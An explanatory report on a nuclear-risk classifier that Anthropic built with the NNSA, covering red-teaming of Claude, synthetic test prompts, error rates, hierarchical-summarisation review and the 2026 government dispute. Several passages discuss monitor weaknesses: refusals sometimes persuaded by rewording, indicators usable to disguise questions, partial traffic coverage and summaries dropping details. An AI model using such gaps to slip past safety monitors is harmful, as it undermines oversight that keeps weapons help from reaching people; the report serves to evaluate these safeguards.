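# Nuclear weapons knowledge classifiers built with government partners

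## What a nuclear weapon requires and what a classifier does

In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier, a model that labels a conversation about nuclear matters as concerning or benign. Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models, and the NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary testing and was already running on real conversations with Claude.

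Sorting such conversations is hard because nuclear technology is dual-use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101* explains that the materials, equipment and expertise used to produce electricity can also be used to make weapons, and that some governments have used a civil programme to disguise a military one. A student of reactor physics and a weapons engineer will ask many of the same questions. How concerning a question is depends on what building a weapon requires.

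### What a weapon programme needs

A weapon programme needs fissile material, explicit design knowledge and tacit knowledge.

Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When a neutron strikes one of its atoms, the atom splits, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other atoms. A reactor runs this chain reaction slowly, while a bomb releases the energy all at once. Other radioactive substances, such as cobalt and caesium, cannot sustain a chain reaction, so a thief could use them to contaminate a street but not to make a nuclear explosive.

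To build a nuclear weapon, a government or terrorist group must produce or steal fissile material, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes as necessary but technically challenging. NTI ranks getting enough of it as the most significant technical hurdle to a weapon, and the Carnegie Endowment (2001) called it the major technical barrier. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, told Canadian parliamentarians that more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into making the material (testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca).

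Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, such as blueprints, equations and textbooks, and so can store, copy and send to a stranger. Much of it is public. The Carnegie Endowment judged that most contemporary states could design an early-generation atomic bomb, and noted that several American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. But it judged that producing a reliable weapon would take a technical team with special facilities and financial support.

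Part of that distance is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends so heavily on this knowledge that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". They argued that if design work stopped and the designers taught no successors, anyone who started again would have to reinvent a good deal and could not simply copy earlier work. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, uses their distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge and adds that people pass on tacit knowledge best in person.

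When Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, opened in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis attributes this partly to missing skill. He also notes that the designers were trying materials and techniques quite unlike those of Los Alamos, which makes the effect of missing skill hard to isolate. He reports that the US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. Overall, he judges that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop an illicit programme, but would make early failures more frequent and the whole effort slower and more expensive.

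Which knowledge is tacit and which is explicit also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Today, laboratories buy a machine and train people to run it.

Bunn's 90% is a share of cost, which is a poor guide to how hard the remaining 10% was. Physicists of the Manhattan Project themselves underestimated the difficulty of designing the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

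The remaining work, turning fissile material into a working weapon, is called weaponisation. The Carnegie Endowment has used the word more narrowly, for only the last step of assembling finished parts into a deliverable weapon. The wider sense is more useful here. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service report, also uses it, counting every necessary step except the production of fissile material. A government can work on weaponisation while it is still producing the material, which takes explicit and tacit knowledge of its own.

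An AI system converses in words, so it can directly convey only explicit knowledge. Whether that knowledge makes a difference depends on uplift, which is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from using an AI system, compared with their other resources. Uplift is different from how alarming an answer looks, though the two are easy to confuse. A frightening paragraph that repeats an encyclopedia gives almost no uplift to a reader who owns the encyclopedia. A dull hint about why an experiment keeps failing might give a lot, as might the name of the right book to someone who would never have found it.

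### Who can tell which answers are dangerous

The US Congress established NNSA in 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, partly out of concern about security in the weapons complex. The agency designs and maintains warheads, works against the spread of nuclear weapons, prepares for nuclear terrorism and supplies the Navy's reactors. NNSA's *Missions* describes its work against proliferation as preventing the spread of the "materials or knowledge" that weapons require, so an AI system that might spread knowledge falls within the agency's mission. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, DOE, through NNSA, leads the US government's testing of frontier AI models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk.

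Most of the expertise is in three national laboratories. Los Alamos or Livermore designed the nuclear part of every US warhead. Sandia has developed the non-nuclear components and fitted the weapons to the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists these three laboratories, four production plants and a test site in Nevada. The government owns all eight sites and contractors run them; a Honeywell subsidiary operates Sandia, for instance. NNSA's *The National Nuclear Security Administration at a Glance* (2024) puts the combined workforce at more than 65,000, of whom only around 2,000 are federal staff at headquarters and field offices.

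Private companies thus already work deep inside the weapons complex, but a company that builds a chatbot for the general public is in a different position. To decide whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous, a reviewer has to know at least whether the answer is correct and whether it would help someone who lacked it. The people with this knowledge work for NNSA and its laboratories, and much of it is Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act keeps secret. They aren't allowed even to say whether an answer is right, because confirming it would reveal the secret and denying it would tell a careful listener which approach to drop. Anthropic's staff could therefore read every answer Claude gives about warheads and still be unable to grade the ones that matter most.

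The government guards this information closely even in its own computing. NNSA announced the authorisation of its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data only in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The AI industry also has reasons to publish little. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warns in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that publications on AI and nuclear threats may create hazards, and it releases material only after expert review.

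NNSA, by contrast, knows which answers are dangerous but does not have Anthropic's users' conversations, which Anthropic has to protect. The two sides worked around this with a list of risk indicators that NNSA wrote so that staff without security clearances could tell concerning conversations from benign ones.

### From score to label

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text. A familiar example is an email spam filter, and Anthropic compares its nuclear tool to one. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of Google's machine learning course, explains how such a filter works. The model gives each email a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. A score of 0.75 means an estimated 75% likelihood. The developer picks a threshold, and every email that scores above it gets the label "spam". The mail program then moves those emails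 to a separate folder.

Suppose a model gives an email a spam score of 0.75. The email goes to the spam folder if the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, but stays in the inbox if the threshold is 0.8.

In the nuclear case, the input is a conversation and the label is "concerning" or "benign". The developer again decides what to do next, and might block the reply, send the conversation to a reviewer or suspend the account.

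Such a tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a benign conversation that the classifier flags as concerning, such as a student's homework on reactors. A false negative is a concerning conversation that it passes as benign. The two are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* carries a correction because it first described the harmful conversations the classifier missed as benign ones wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation generally produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. In a spam filter, a false negative wastes a second of the reader's time. With nuclear weapons, the consequences of both errors are larger and much harder to estimate, so setting the threshold is as much a policy decision as a technical one.

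Three measures describe how well a classifier performs. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of concerning conversations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are concerning, and it matters most to a reviewer working through many flags.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are in fact concerning. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of benign conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

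precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a spam filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. If it receives 1,000 emails, half of them spam, it flags 475 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones, so its precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) is 99%. If it receives a million emails, of which only 1,000 are spam, it flags 950 spam messages and 9,990 legitimate ones, and its precision falls below 9%. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second has so much more legitimate mail than spam that wrongly flagged messages far outnumber correctly flagged ones.

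Rarity also makes accuracy a poor measure. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a century of daily predictions about an event that occurred on 25 days. A model that always predicts "no" is right 99.93% of the time but never detects the event. Since Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, any accuracy figure for its classifier should be reported with the proportion of concerning conversations in the test.

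### Refusal, data removal and red-teaming

Claude may decline a question about building a weapon without the classifier being involved, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. The refusal comes from the same model that holds the knowledge, and a user who finds the right wording can sometimes persuade it to answer. A classifier of this kind is a separate model that labels the conversation whether or not Claude answered. It can therefore be right to flag an exchange in which Claude refused and revealed nothing dangerous, because the user asked for something concerning.

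Before training a model, a developer can delete documents on weapons from its data so that the model can reveal less. The drawbacks are that reactor engineers, doctors and arms control experts rely on much of the same physics, and that a capable model may infer some of what is missing from what remains. A classifier screens how people use the model without changing what it has learned. Both methods need someone to identify the dangerous material, so a company that removes data still depends on the government's experts.

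Red-teaming is a test in which experts pose as adversaries and try to get dangerous answers from a model. The developer uses the findings to decide which safeguards to build, but the testing itself doesn't block any answers. Red-teaming is also only as good as the testers' ability to recognise a dangerous answer, which is why it mattered that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude for a year before work on the classifier began.

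In machine learning, "classification" means predicting which of a set of categories an example belongs to, according to Saylor Academy teaching material taken from Google. In government, it means the legal act of making information secret. Both meanings appear in Anthropic's description of the project, in which NNSA developed its list at a "classification level" that allowed the agency to share it, and Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier. This report uses "security classification" for the legal act and "classifier" only for the model.

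A classifier's label doesn't always match whether a conversation contains legally secret information. A classifier might label a chat benign although it contains a secret that nobody at the company could recognise as one. It might also correctly label a chat concerning because of what the user is evidently trying to do, even if every fact in it is public. So neither secrecy law nor the label determines which nuclear knowledge is dangerous, and somebody has to draw that boundary before a classifier can apply it. How much it matters to guard the boundary is a separate question, because a person who learned everything an AI system could tell them would still have no fissile material.

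## How a company and a nuclear agency work together without exchanging secrets

NNSA began working on that boundary in April 2024, sixteen months before the classifier was announced, when its staff started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the tests public that November. The pilot was to run until February 2025 so that NNSA could also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

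### Testing a model where secrets are allowed

The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, a computer system that the government has approved for information at its highest classification level. Anthropic told Axios it believed no frontier model had run in one before. The company prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

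NNSA needed a secure environment because experts can give away secrets by asking questions. A precise question shows which details the expert considers important, and a follow-up can show that the model's first answer was wrong. If NNSA's experts had used the public version of Claude, ordinary commercial servers would have stored a record of their conversations. A secure environment lets the government use the company's model and keep the conversations itself.

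Anthropic has said little about how this environment worked. It was presumably separate from the cloud environment NNSA authorised in 2026, although FedScoop reports that Amazon is involved in that one too.

Anthropic did not disclose the testers' findings, because the work was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

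### Turning a list of signs into a classifier

After a year of testing, NNSA used its findings to write the list of risk indicators that it could share with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the list distinguishes conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

A list of warning signs can help people spot danger without revealing secrets. The US Commerce Department already gives exporters such a list. It tells them to be suspicious when a product does not suit the buyer's line of business, such as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. A sales clerk can apply that rule without knowing what a weapons programme would do with the computers. NNSA's indicators are not public, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble such rules.

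Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams then built a classifier from the list. To test it, they needed conversations whose correct labels were already known. Users' real conversations with Claude would have been the most realistic test, but Anthropic would not give them to a government agency. NNSA had conversations from a year of red-teaming, but could not release any that touched on secrets.

The two sides solved this with synthetic data, which is text that someone writes or generates for a test instead of collecting it from users. Anthropic describes a cycle with these steps:

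1. NNSA supplied example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the cycle began again.

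In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, an Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts and that the company had generated them to protect users' privacy. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, but Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing.

Anthropic could show NNSA all of the prompts because no user had written them. Anthropic generated them from examples that NNSA had chosen to share, so they should have contained no secrets.

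The form of NNSA's feedback also protected its secrets. Agreeing that a conversation is "concerning" reveals much less than confirming a technical answer, because a conversation can be concerning even if every technical claim in it is false.

This protection is limited because labels can themselves reveal secrets. Suppose two prompts differed only in one technical detail, and NNSA labelled one concerning and the other benign. Anyone who saw both labels would learn that the detail mattered. A few hundred prompts about the general character of a conversation carry little of this risk. A classifier that made much finer distinctions would need more detailed labels, so it would be harder to build without revealing secrets.

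NNSA's checks could confirm that the classifier applied the list as NNSA intended, at least to these prompts, but not that the list was complete. The classifier might miss a request for help with a weapon if no indicator described it, and a test built from the same indicators would be unlikely to expose the gap.

The same division of knowledge applies when the classifier runs on real conversations. Anthropic reports that its staff decided which flagged conversations were benign. They did so without the secret knowledge behind NNSA's list, and NNSA's experts did not see the conversations.

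Some company employees could get security clearances to narrow this gap. They could then judge the hardest cases knowing both the conversation and the secrets. But they couldn't explain their decisions to colleagues without clearances or build what they knew into a classifier that runs on commercial servers. An indicator list that ordinary staff can use avoids both problems, though it leaves out whatever NNSA could not write down for people without clearances.

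### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see who took part, the order in which they worked and the main test results. Anthropic is not the only source for the fact that NNSA tested its models. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at NNSA, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise suited it to this kind of evaluation.

Anthropic's account leaves out the risk indicators, the detailed findings from red-teaming, how many times the two sides repeated the cycle, and how often NNSA disagreed with a label. It describes the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors "a percentage" of Claude's traffic, without giving the percentage.

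It makes sense to keep the indicators private, because people could use the list to disguise their questions from the classifier. The same goes for most of the test prompts. The number of rounds and the rate of disagreement seem harder to misuse, and publishing them would help outsiders judge how thorough the process was. If NNSA disputed one label in a hundred, that would suggest Anthropic had understood the list well, but if it disputed one in five, readers would want to know how the two sides settled the differences.

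An auditor with security clearances could check whether the indicators cover the main dangers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and regularly reviews NNSA's programmes, could compare the list of indicators with the red-team findings and report its conclusion without publishing either document. Without such a review, the public has to trust the two organisations that built the tool.

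### NNSA's mandate and its money

The government gave DOE a role in testing AI before NNSA first tested Claude. In October 2023, President Biden directed DOE by executive order to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce outputs that posed nuclear, biological or other threats. A year later, he issued a national security memorandum on AI that, according to Axios, called on DOE and other agencies to run safety tests in classified settings. The memorandum gave a firmer basis to NNSA's testing of Claude, which had begun six months earlier.

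The legal basis became less clear in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order and told officials to review the policies that had followed from it. The Department of Energy still says it leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear risk and coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. But its description doesn't cite the 2024 memorandum, so it doesn't show whether the memorandum is still in force.

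A June 2026 executive order covers voluntary government access to models before their release. The framework for that access has not been published, so NNSA's role in it is unclear.

NNSA has also received money for this work. In December 2025 it began a project with $28.372 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to improve their computer systems. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* divides the project into three parts:

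- **Wildfire monitoring.** Software will draw the boundaries of fires automatically, so that analysts can check maps instead of drawing them.
- **Radiological emergencies.** NNSA will move a tool for assessing radiological incidents from desktop computers to the cloud, so that it can exchange data with other emergency systems.
- **AI infrastructure.** NNSA will get better facilities to build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security.

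The $28.372 million covers more than testing companies' models. The Technology Modernization Fund does not break the money down among the three parts, and the AI part also covers models that NNSA builds for its own use. NNSA had committed about $7.8 million of the total, or 27%, at the fund's latest count.

NNSA leads the government's nuclear testing of AI, but in the project description for the award, it lists its limited AI infrastructure as a weakness that prevents it from evaluating models rapidly.

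Speed matters because companies release new models often. NNSA's pilot covered Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released several newer models by the time it announced the classifier. At an Amazon event in 2026, NNSA head Brandon Williams said the government could no longer "set the pace" in AI and could not keep up if it took five to seven years to buy technology, FedScoop reported. For the previous 30 years, the agency had been a leading customer for the world's most powerful computers, which it uses to model thermonuclear explosions.

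A finding about one model may be out of date when its successor appears. Indicators based on what users ask for should last longer, because a person who wants a weapon needs much the same help whichever model they use. This is an advantage of turning red-teaming results into a classifier. But a more capable model could still make new kinds of help possible, and NNSA would have to test that model to find out.

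### Supplying models and building safeguards

AI companies have made several agreements with the nuclear laboratories, but most are not about safeguards. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply its reasoning models to the US national laboratories. Los Alamos was to run one on its Venado supercomputer, which researchers from Livermore and Sandia would share. OpenAI said the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. But the agreement was mainly meant to give government scientists a research tool, whereas Anthropic's classifier monitors conversations between Claude and its users.

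Anthropic supplies models to the laboratories too. In July, Anthropic announced in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) that Claude would become available to about 10,000 people at Livermore, for research on subjects that included nuclear deterrence. The classifier announcement followed a month later, so Livermore's parent agency was testing Anthropic's models for danger while the laboratory was expanding its use of them.

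| Arrangement | What the company provides | What the government provides | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's red-teaming of Claude | Models to test | Expert testers | To find dangerous answers |
| The nuclear classifier | The classifier and test prompts | Risk indicators, example prompts and checks on labels | To flag concerning conversations |
| OpenAI's laboratory agreement | Reasoning models | Researchers and a supercomputer | To support government research |
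| Claude at Livermore | Claude for about 10,000 people | Researchers and their projects | To support government research |

OpenAI has also tested its models for nuclear risk. In the system card for o1, a safety report it published in December 2024, the company said its nuclear assessment was inherently limited because it had used no secret information. The same difficulty had led Anthropic to work with NNSA. OpenAI called for more work with DOE and NNSA.

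Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It described the partnership as a possible "blueprint" for any developer working with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

That is plausible for the software, because building a classifier is a familiar task once a company has the indicators. Getting the same amount of NNSA's time would be harder. If five more developers each wanted a year of red-teaming and several rounds of checks, the agency would need far more testers and computing power, and it had already identified its computing as a weakness. The companies could share one indicator list, but each would still need to test its own classifier.

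Anthropic's announcement did not name any company that had adopted the approach. Later adoption might be hard for outsiders to see, because the forum publishes material on AI and nuclear threats only after expert review.

This kind of classifier works where the developer runs the model and can monitor conversations. Developers who release models for anyone to download could not use the blueprint in the same way, because users can run those models on their own computers without the classifier. NNSA could still test such a model, but it would have to do so before the release.

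Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The UK has nuclear weapons and its own weapons laboratory, so it has the necessary expertise. But the institute's published work on weapons has mostly been about chemistry and biology.

### Whether companies gain access to government data

One worry about these partnerships is that they will give private companies access to sensitive government data. AI companies want data that their competitors don't have, and the nuclear laboratories hold decades of experimental results that exist nowhere else. A partnership brings a company's products, and perhaps its staff, closer to those results. As the laboratories come to rely on the products, the government finds it harder to refuse the company more access. A project that began as a safety measure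 could therefore help a company obtain data or influence it would not otherwise have.

The classifier project was set up so that NNSA did not have to hand over experimental data or weapon designs. NNSA tested Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list it had written for people without clearances, some example prompts and comments on the results. For the classifier itself, this is a convincing answer to the concern about sharing secrets, provided that NNSA chose the contents of the list carefully.

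It is less convincing for agreements to supply models. When laboratory scientists use Claude or an OpenAI model in their research, they enter their own work into it. Whether the company can see, keep or train on that material depends on the contract and on who controls the computers. A promise about the classifier doesn't cover this, which is another reason to distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

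A company can also benefit without receiving any data. To let NNSA test Claude, Anthropic had to get it working in a Top Secret environment, and a company that has done this once is better placed to sell to other agencies. Axios reported in 2024 that the test prepared the way for similar partnerships, at a time when AI companies were competing for government contracts. This gives the company a commercial reason to present the partnership as a success, though it doesn't make the safety work less useful.

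The opposite worry is that a nuclear weapons agency might gain access to the public's conversations. Synthetic prompts prevent this during testing because they let NNSA check the classifier without reading anything a user wrote.

### The 2026 dispute with the government

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for every lawful purpose. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the argument came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not about the classifier.

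News reports differ on the president's deadline for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* said most agencies had to stop immediately and the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* said the six months applied to agencies that used the technology at various levels. NASA, a civilian agency, planned to meet a six-month deadline.

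An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That appeared to include NNSA's red-teaming, because government staff have to use Claude to test it. DOE did not respond when FedScoop asked about its plans to phase out Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* explains that agencies' public lists of their AI uses exclude national security work, so they probably would not show whether NNSA had stopped its red-teaming.

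None of these reports gives the outcome of the review for NNSA's work with Anthropic. The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which runs on the company's own systems and relies on a list that the company already has. But the order could have stopped NNSA from testing newer models or revising the indicators. The classifier would then have kept running without anyone from NNSA checking whether it still covered the main dangers.

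Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further than the president's order by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and announcing that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. This could have affected the nuclear laboratories even though they belong to DOE, because some of the contractors that run them, such as Honeywell, also work for the military.

Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that such actions would discourage companies from speaking frankly with the government about how it should use their technology. She thought frankness was especially important in national security, where the public can see less. The classifier project depended on frank discussion, since Anthropic had volunteered its models for testing by experts who might find serious faults in them.

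In August 2026, federal district judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour, striking down the supply chain designation under one statute and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). She doubted that the government was sincere about its security concerns, partly because it had been using Anthropic's Mythos model during the dispute. A separate case about a designation under another statute, which covers federal purchasing more broadly, was still before an appeals court in early September.

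Officials gave conflicting accounts of where this left Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that the company and the government were "in tune together". A day later Emil Michael, who leads research and engineering at the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk. DOE's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude and that the department had first bought it in 2024. That suggests strong demand for Claude as a working tool at DOE, but it doesn't show whether NNSA is still testing Anthropic's models.

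## What the classifier's test results show

Anthropic tested the classifier on 300 or more synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop. Anthropic reported that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and correctly labeled 96.2% of all prompts.

The other 5.2% of concerning prompts were false negatives, which Axios at first mistook for false positives. The false-positive rate was zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical and research discussions. The strength of this evidence depends on how many benign prompts the test contained. Anthropic did not publish that number, but it can be estimated from the three figures the company did publish.

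### Estimating what the test contained

Let *p* be the share of test prompts that were concerning. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every wrong label was a missed concerning prompt, and

accuracy = 1 − 0.052 × *p*.

An accuracy of 0.962 implies that the share of concerning prompts was *p* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would be concerning and 80 benign. This is an inference from rounded figures, so the share could be anywhere between about 71% and 75%. If the set was slightly larger than 300, the only whole numbers that fit are 12 missed prompts out of about 230 concerning ones.

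With this mix, a program that labelled every prompt "concerning" would have been 73% accurate. The mix affects the classifier's accuracy too. If half the prompts had been benign, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of 97.4%. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't depend on the mix, so they are better for comparison with a later test.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 100 still has a 45% chance of getting 80 in a row right. To find the highest false-positive rate *f* that is consistent with the result, we can ask what rate would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

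(1 − *f*)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3.7%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. After *n* trials without an error, the error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So the classifier might flag anywhere from none to one in 27 benign nuclear conversations.

The detection rate is uncertain too. If the classifier missed 12 of about 230 concerning prompts, its true miss rate is probably between 3% and 9%.

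These ranges assume that the prompts were independent and resembled real conversations. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples, so many were probably variations on the same themes, which would make them a weaker test than the same number of unrelated prompts. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds of testing. If the published scores came from prompts that had already guided a revision, they probably overstate how well the classifier performs. Anthropic does not say whether the final round used new prompts.

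The prompts may also have been easier to classify than real conversations. Anthropic says they were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and real traffic proved "more complex and surprising".

### Why most flags could be false

Concerning conversations are probably very rare. Suppose users have 10 million conversations with Claude, of which 1 in 100,000 is concerning. Both numbers are assumptions, since Anthropic has published neither. There would then be 100 concerning conversations, and a classifier with the published detection rate would flag about 95 of them. The number of false flags depends on the false-positive rate across all conversations:

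| False-positive rate | False flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 99 of every 100 flags here would be false. By the rule of three, Anthropic would have to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false positive to show that the rate was below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to show that it was below 0.001%.

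The actual false positive rate across all conversations may be near the bottom of the table, because most people ask Claude about things like code, recipes and homework, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters and all the false positives are among those. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7% of them, it would produce only about 370 false flags in 10 million conversations. Reviewers could cope with that number, but about four out of five flagged conversations would still be harmless.

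Raising the threshold would reduce false flags but increase misses. The alternative is a second stage of review, which can use slower and more expensive methods because it handles only the flagged conversations.

In the case with 10,000 false flags, if the second stage clears 99% of them and keeps 90% of the correct flags, about 100 false flags and 85 correct ones remain. Precision rises from below 1% to 46%. However, the second stage also wrongly clears about ten concerning conversations, and it can't recover the five that the classifier missed because it never receives them.

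### How hierarchical summarisation works

Anthropic's second stage uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They had developed it to monitor computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer for a user.

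In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two, but thousands of similar requests from one account would make it clearer which is happening.

The method has four steps:

1. A model reduces each exchange, which may be as long as a book, to a short summary. The summary records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the language used.
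2. The model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report refers to specific exchanges as examples.
3. The model grades how harmful the pattern appears, using written guidance.
4. A person reads the reports that the grades single out. If they agree that a report suggests a violation, they check the exchanges it refers to and a random sample of others.

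During what Anthropic calls "recent events in the Middle East", the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic does not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. When hierarchical summarisation reviewed the flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as harmless.

A single question about how close a country is to building a nuclear bomb could come from someone worried by the news or from someone who wants to build a weapon. If the same user's other flagged questions are about air strikes, inspectors and ceasefire talks, the user is much more likely to be following the news.

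This episode shows that the classifier produced false positives in real use, although it had produced none in testing. It also suggests that the false-positive rate changes with the news. In a nuclear crisis, far more people ask innocent questions about nuclear weapons, so false flags increase just when reviewers would least want the distraction.

There is some evidence that the summaries are reliable. Anthropic staff compared summaries of computer use with the original exchanges, and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether the use was harmful. But an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote those summaries, and they were not about nuclear technology. A single technical detail might make a nuclear conversation concerning, and an otherwise good summary could leave it out. Anthropic has not published how often hierarchical summarisation wrongly clears a concerning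 nuclear conversation.

The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Sumers and colleagues report that it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although their guidance did not specifically mention such attempts. This could help fill gaps in NNSA's risk indicators, but only if the method is also run on conversations that the nuclear classifier has not flagged. Anthropic describes using it only on flagged conversations.

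### What happened in real use

Anthropic's best evidence that the classifier detects concerning conversations in real use comes from red-teamers on its own staff. Some of them were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was in use, and it flagged those prompts. This was a useful blind test because they had not written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they wrote or how many the classifier missed, so the detection rate is unknown. Someone who wanted a weapon would also have more reason than a red-teamer to hide their purpose.

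The red-teamers are the only example of a correct flag in Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the report's seven categories, none of which is nuclear: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and covert copying of Claude's capabilities. The closest case is a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, which Anthropic classed as conventional weapons work.

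Nuclear cases may be absent because nobody made a serious attempt, because the classifier missed the attempts, or because Anthropic found some and kept them private. It isn't possible to tell which from the report.

How much of Claude's traffic the classifier monitors also matters. If it monitors a random share *s* of conversations and detects a share *d* of the concerning ones it monitors, it flags only *s* × *d* of all concerning conversations. Suppose it monitors 10% of traffic. With the published detection rate, it would flag only about 9.5% of concerning conversations. It would do better against a persistent user, because the chance of flagging at least one of that user's *k* concerning conversations is

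1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)ᵏ.

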